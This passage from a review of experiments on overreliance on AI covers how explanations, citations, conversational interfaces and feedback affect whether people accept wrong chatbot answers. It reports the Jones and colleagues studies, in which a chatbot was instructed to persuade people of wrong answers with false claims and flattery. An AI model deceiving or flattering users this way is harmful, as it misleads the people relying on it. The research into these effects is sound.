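People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more likely. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

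Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers was small enough to be chance on its own, but it fits the older studies. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, but only 28% did if they saw one. Participants were also more confident in their own final answers when they saw explanations.

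Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by 6, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Another 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

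People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, as three of the 12 were. In one case, the answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so the questions themselves may account for some of the gap.

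### The best design depends on how often the model is wrong

Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than a good chatbot is on ordinary questions. The earlier formula for final accuracy gives a rough estimate of how accurate people would be with a better model.

| What users see | Users' accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | Users' accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time |
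|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

With the weaker model, people are most accurate when they see only sources, but the difference between this and seeing sources with an explanation is too small to conclude much from. With the stronger model, people are most accurate when they see both. Sources alone and sources with an explanation give equal accuracy when the model is right about 57% of the time. An explanation alone gives higher accuracy than sources alone once the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

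The calculation assumes that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers whatever the model's accuracy, which they might not. The questions were also unusually hard. Participants rejected many correct answers that seemed unlikely, so in the table people with the stronger model are right at most 74.2% of the time, though they could reach 90% by accepting every answer. They would probably reject fewer correct answers on easier questions.

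Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Over 1,000 questions answered by the stronger model, removing the explanations but keeping the sources leads users to accept about nine fewer wrong answers and reject about 59 more correct ones. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may be true for a drug dose, where a needless rejection means a phone call to a pharmacist, but is unlikely for a question about Brazil's population.

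### Citations that few people open

If most readers never open the links, a citation may reassure them even if it is irrelevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In their study, 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citation, one or five. The links were either results of a web search for the answer's text or irrelevant links that belonged to other people's questions.

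Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression, citations added 0.39 points, but random ones added 0.27 less, which left them only 0.13 above no citations. According to the abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random, but the researchers directly compared random citations with no citations only for answers whose random links people had checked, and there they found no difference. They also treated the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so their results look more certain than they are.

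The experiment is fair evidence that people trust an answer slightly more when it has citations and that they partly notice when the links are irrelevant. It does not show what participants would have done with the answers. They could ask about things they already knew, which may partly explain why trust was high throughout.

People checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. They rated the answers they checked lower than the others, perhaps because they already doubted those answers or because checking made them doubtful. People who checked a random link did not rate the chatbot's later answers any lower.

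How often people check answers varies widely with the setting. When sources were available, participants checked them in 64% of cases in the study where Kim and colleagues watched people think aloud, but in only 26% in the online experiment. People who know a researcher is watching are probably more careful. Transcripts of real conversations, such as those Biswas and Lin classified, show when users question an answer in the chat, but not when they open another tab or ask a colleague.

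Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded such outside checks. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot answered each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

Access to other sources did not eliminate overreliance. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked everything, even when the chatbot was right, because they assumed the questions were too hard for it. Others never saw a reason to check. This is a problem for any design that relies on readers to notice and check doubtful answers, because the people most likely to check are those who were already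 suspicious.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner and found that people agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. Participants who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, while those who used ordinary web search did not. But people chose their own sources and may have searched the web for the questions that confused them most, so this does not prove that a second chatbot is the better check. Participants also received £0.10 per question answered, which gave them little financial reason to answer correctly.

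Even a conscientious user cannot check every claim. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in conversations where people seek information contain a claim worth checking.

### Explaining a model in conversation

Conversational XAI could make explanations more useful, because people can ask for the explanation they need. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision. One group saw only the prediction. Another could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot with menus, and a fourth used a version of this chatbot that also brought up the facts they had based their first decision on. A fifth group could type questions freely to a chatbot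 built on GPT-4.

The table uses the two measures of appropriate reliance introduced earlier. RAIR is how often people switched to the right answer after good advice, and RSR is how often they kept a right answer despite bad advice.

| Interface | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
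| Chatbot with menus | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that brings up the user's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Every interface with explanations made people much worse at resisting bad advice. The gain from good advice was statistically significant only for the chatbot with menus. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, and all of them did worse than the AI alone. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot took nearly three times as long as those who saw only the prediction and were about equally accurate.

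Conversation does not seem to be the main cause, since people did about as badly with the dashboard as with the menu chatbots. But users of the GPT-4 chatbot kept fewer right answers than dashboard users, and they were worse than any other group with explanations at identifying which facts mattered most to the AI. He and colleagues suggest that fluent explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", where people feel they understand something better than they do. This is plausible, but they did not measure the illusion directly.

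The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The AI was wrong on about three of the ten applications, so each person's RSR depends on three decisions at most. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan. However, the harm from explanations appeared with all four interfaces, so it is unlikely to be due to the design of any one of them.

### Errors and tone in reasoning text

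In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice errors in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

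| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, which are visible in the text, but usually missed gaps in the reasoning. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it far less (1.99).

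Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined untampered reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of it. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because people also leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention. But readers have a much harder time noticing a missing step than a false statement.

An automatic checker does not fully solve this. Models asked to find the same planted errors also did worst on missing steps. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

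The researchers also compared hedged wording ("might", "perhaps") with confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The share of people who reported an error fell from 50% with hedged wording to 41% with confident wording, while average trust barely changed. These percentages are too low to cover only the faulty reasoning, so they seem to include the sound reasoning, where a reported error is a false alarm. Confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as real detections. The effect was strongest when the reasoning had missing steps, which suggests that confident wording did lead people to miss some errors.

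These people were judging moral questions, on which readers have their own opinions and there is no agreed correct answer. The researchers had also explicitly asked them to look for an error. Someone reading a chatbot's reasoning at home isn't asked to do that and would probably notice fewer errors.

### What people learn from a chatbot's record

People might learn over time how reliable a chatbot is instead of judging each explanation. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer and allowed it to make false claims.

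In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Half of the students found out the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, each student started out with the right answer and was about 95% sure of it, and the chatbot argued for a wrong one. The table shows how many students the chatbot talked out of the right answer.

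| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not learn to distrust the chatbot that was always wrong. It misled 48% of them, while the other chatbot misled 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With feedback, most students resisted the chatbot that was always wrong.

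Feedback also had a drawback, because the students most likely to give up a right answer were those who had seen the chatbot be right four times. Their trust was reasonable given its record, but they couldn't tell from that record which answer would be the first wrong one. People who use a good chatbot are usually in the same position, since it is right often enough for them to trust it and occasionally wrong without warning.

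In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. Among students who had received feedback, the chatbot changed the answers of 95% if it had always been right before and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, it changed the answers of about 89%, whatever its record. Students' trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

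Some students received only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by the chatbot's choice. Across all the groups in the third experiment, 17% of students who received hints were misled, compared with 42% of those who had conversations. As in the loan study, people found wrong advice more persuasive when they could discuss it.

In the fourth experiment, people received advice from either a chatbot or another participant, without being told which. The chatbot persuaded them in 83% of conversations and the human advisers in 65%. The chatbot was more persuasive with a record of good advice than with a mixed record (90% against 55%), but a good record hardly helped the human advisers (51% against 45%). The human advisers often gave poor reasons even for correct answers.

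Prior knowledge gives people some protection against being misled. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, the chatbot was about equally persuasive for true and false answers if people were 50% sure of their own answer. If they were 90% sure, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the true answer. People who scored higher on need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thought), which also mattered in the meal study, were somewhat harder to persuade. Flattery was associated with successful persuasion, but the chatbot may have flattered people because they were already starting to agree.

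These numbers probably overstate the danger from a chatbot's unintentional mistakes, because an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to win the argument and may back down when a user objects. Even the chatbots instructed to win conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer, and they rarely persuaded the user after conceding.

### Experts who can see the results

Results were much better in the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues organised, where players competed for prizes and could watch how the AI agents performed. On questions that teams answered both before and after seeing two agents' suggestions, their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have given 77.6%. When teams started with a correct answer, they switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

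That figure is low partly because at least one agent often agreed with the team. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had been right switched to it more than 10% of the time. Teams more often made the mistake of rejecting good advice. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time. A second opinion can therefore reinforce a mistake, which is a risk for anyone who checks one chatbot against another.

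With practice, teams got better at choosing between agents that disagreed on hard questions. They picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later on. But they still judged explanations partly by superficial features, favoring those that quoted the question or repeated its words. Agents were more likely to be right when their explanations showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Among the leading features, only basing the explanation on evidence in the question predicted both accuracy and trust.

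Another part of the game required teams to decide in advance whether an agent could answer without them. They could silence an agent for the rest of a game, and a wrong answer from an active agent lost them five points. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing agents than they would have by leaving them on, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. They usually silenced an agent only after it had lost them points. A user deciding whether to let an agent book travel or send emails faces a similar choice, but a mistake there may have more serious consequences.

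The tournament had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed. But it shows that experts who get quick feedback can use AI heavily without overrelying on it.

### Why the results differ

Three of these studies recorded people's own answers before giving them advice, so their results are roughly comparable. The table shows how often people whose first answer was right switched to follow wrong advice.

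| Study | Participants | Feedback during the task | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, prediction alone | Online volunteers, loan decisions | None reported | 43% |
| He and colleagues, with explanations | Online volunteers, loan decisions | None reported | 71% to 89% |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment, conversations | Students, science and logic | None | 38% to 48% |
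| Jones and colleagues, third experiment, conversations | Students, science and logic | After each answer | 21% to 67% |
| Gor and colleagues, both agents wrong together | Quiz experts, quiz questions | During the games | Over 10% |

All of these people chose an answer before they saw the advice, so choosing first is not enough to keep people from being misled. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more. A quiz player who knows why an answer is right can see where an agent's argument fails, while a volunteer with no experience of lending has little basis for questioning a chart of important factors. The students with strong, correct beliefs were in between. They resisted false arguments better than unsure students did, but many still gave in.

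Besides their expertise, however, the quiz players had teammates, rivals and a reason to care, and no experiment here separated these influences. A study would need to give experts and novices the same questions, with and without feedback, to find out how much each influence contributes.

The effort of checking explains another part of the pattern. In the large mazes, explanations let people check an answer quickly instead of searching for a long time, and overreliance fell. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent about two minutes on a question, compared with one minute for those who had sources but did not open them. Most people skipped the links, which is unsurprising because their pay did not depend on how many answers they got right. Contradictions within an explanation took no extra effort to find, and they lowered acceptance of wrong answers about as much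 as the links did.

This suggests designers should make errors visible where the user is already looking. A health chatbot could show the leaflet's sentence about the dose beside its own statement, so a patient could compare the two numbers in a few seconds. This would not help if the chatbot had found the wrong leaflet, and none of these experiments tested it with patients.

Feedback on a chatbot's answers is hardest to provide where people need it most. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code often learns within seconds whether it works, and can learn over time which tasks the chatbot handles badly. A patient may never find out that a tablet would have worked better with food, and someone who asks about history or a legal right may never learn whether the answer was correct. The closest evidence for those settings comes from the experiments without feedback, in which people kept following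 a chatbot that had been wrong every time.

A developer could supply some of the missing feedback by telling users how often the chatbot has been right about similar questions, or by having them practise on questions with known answers. The practice should include convincing mistakes from a system that is usually right, because the students who had seen four good answers in a row were the most likely to accept the bad one that followed.
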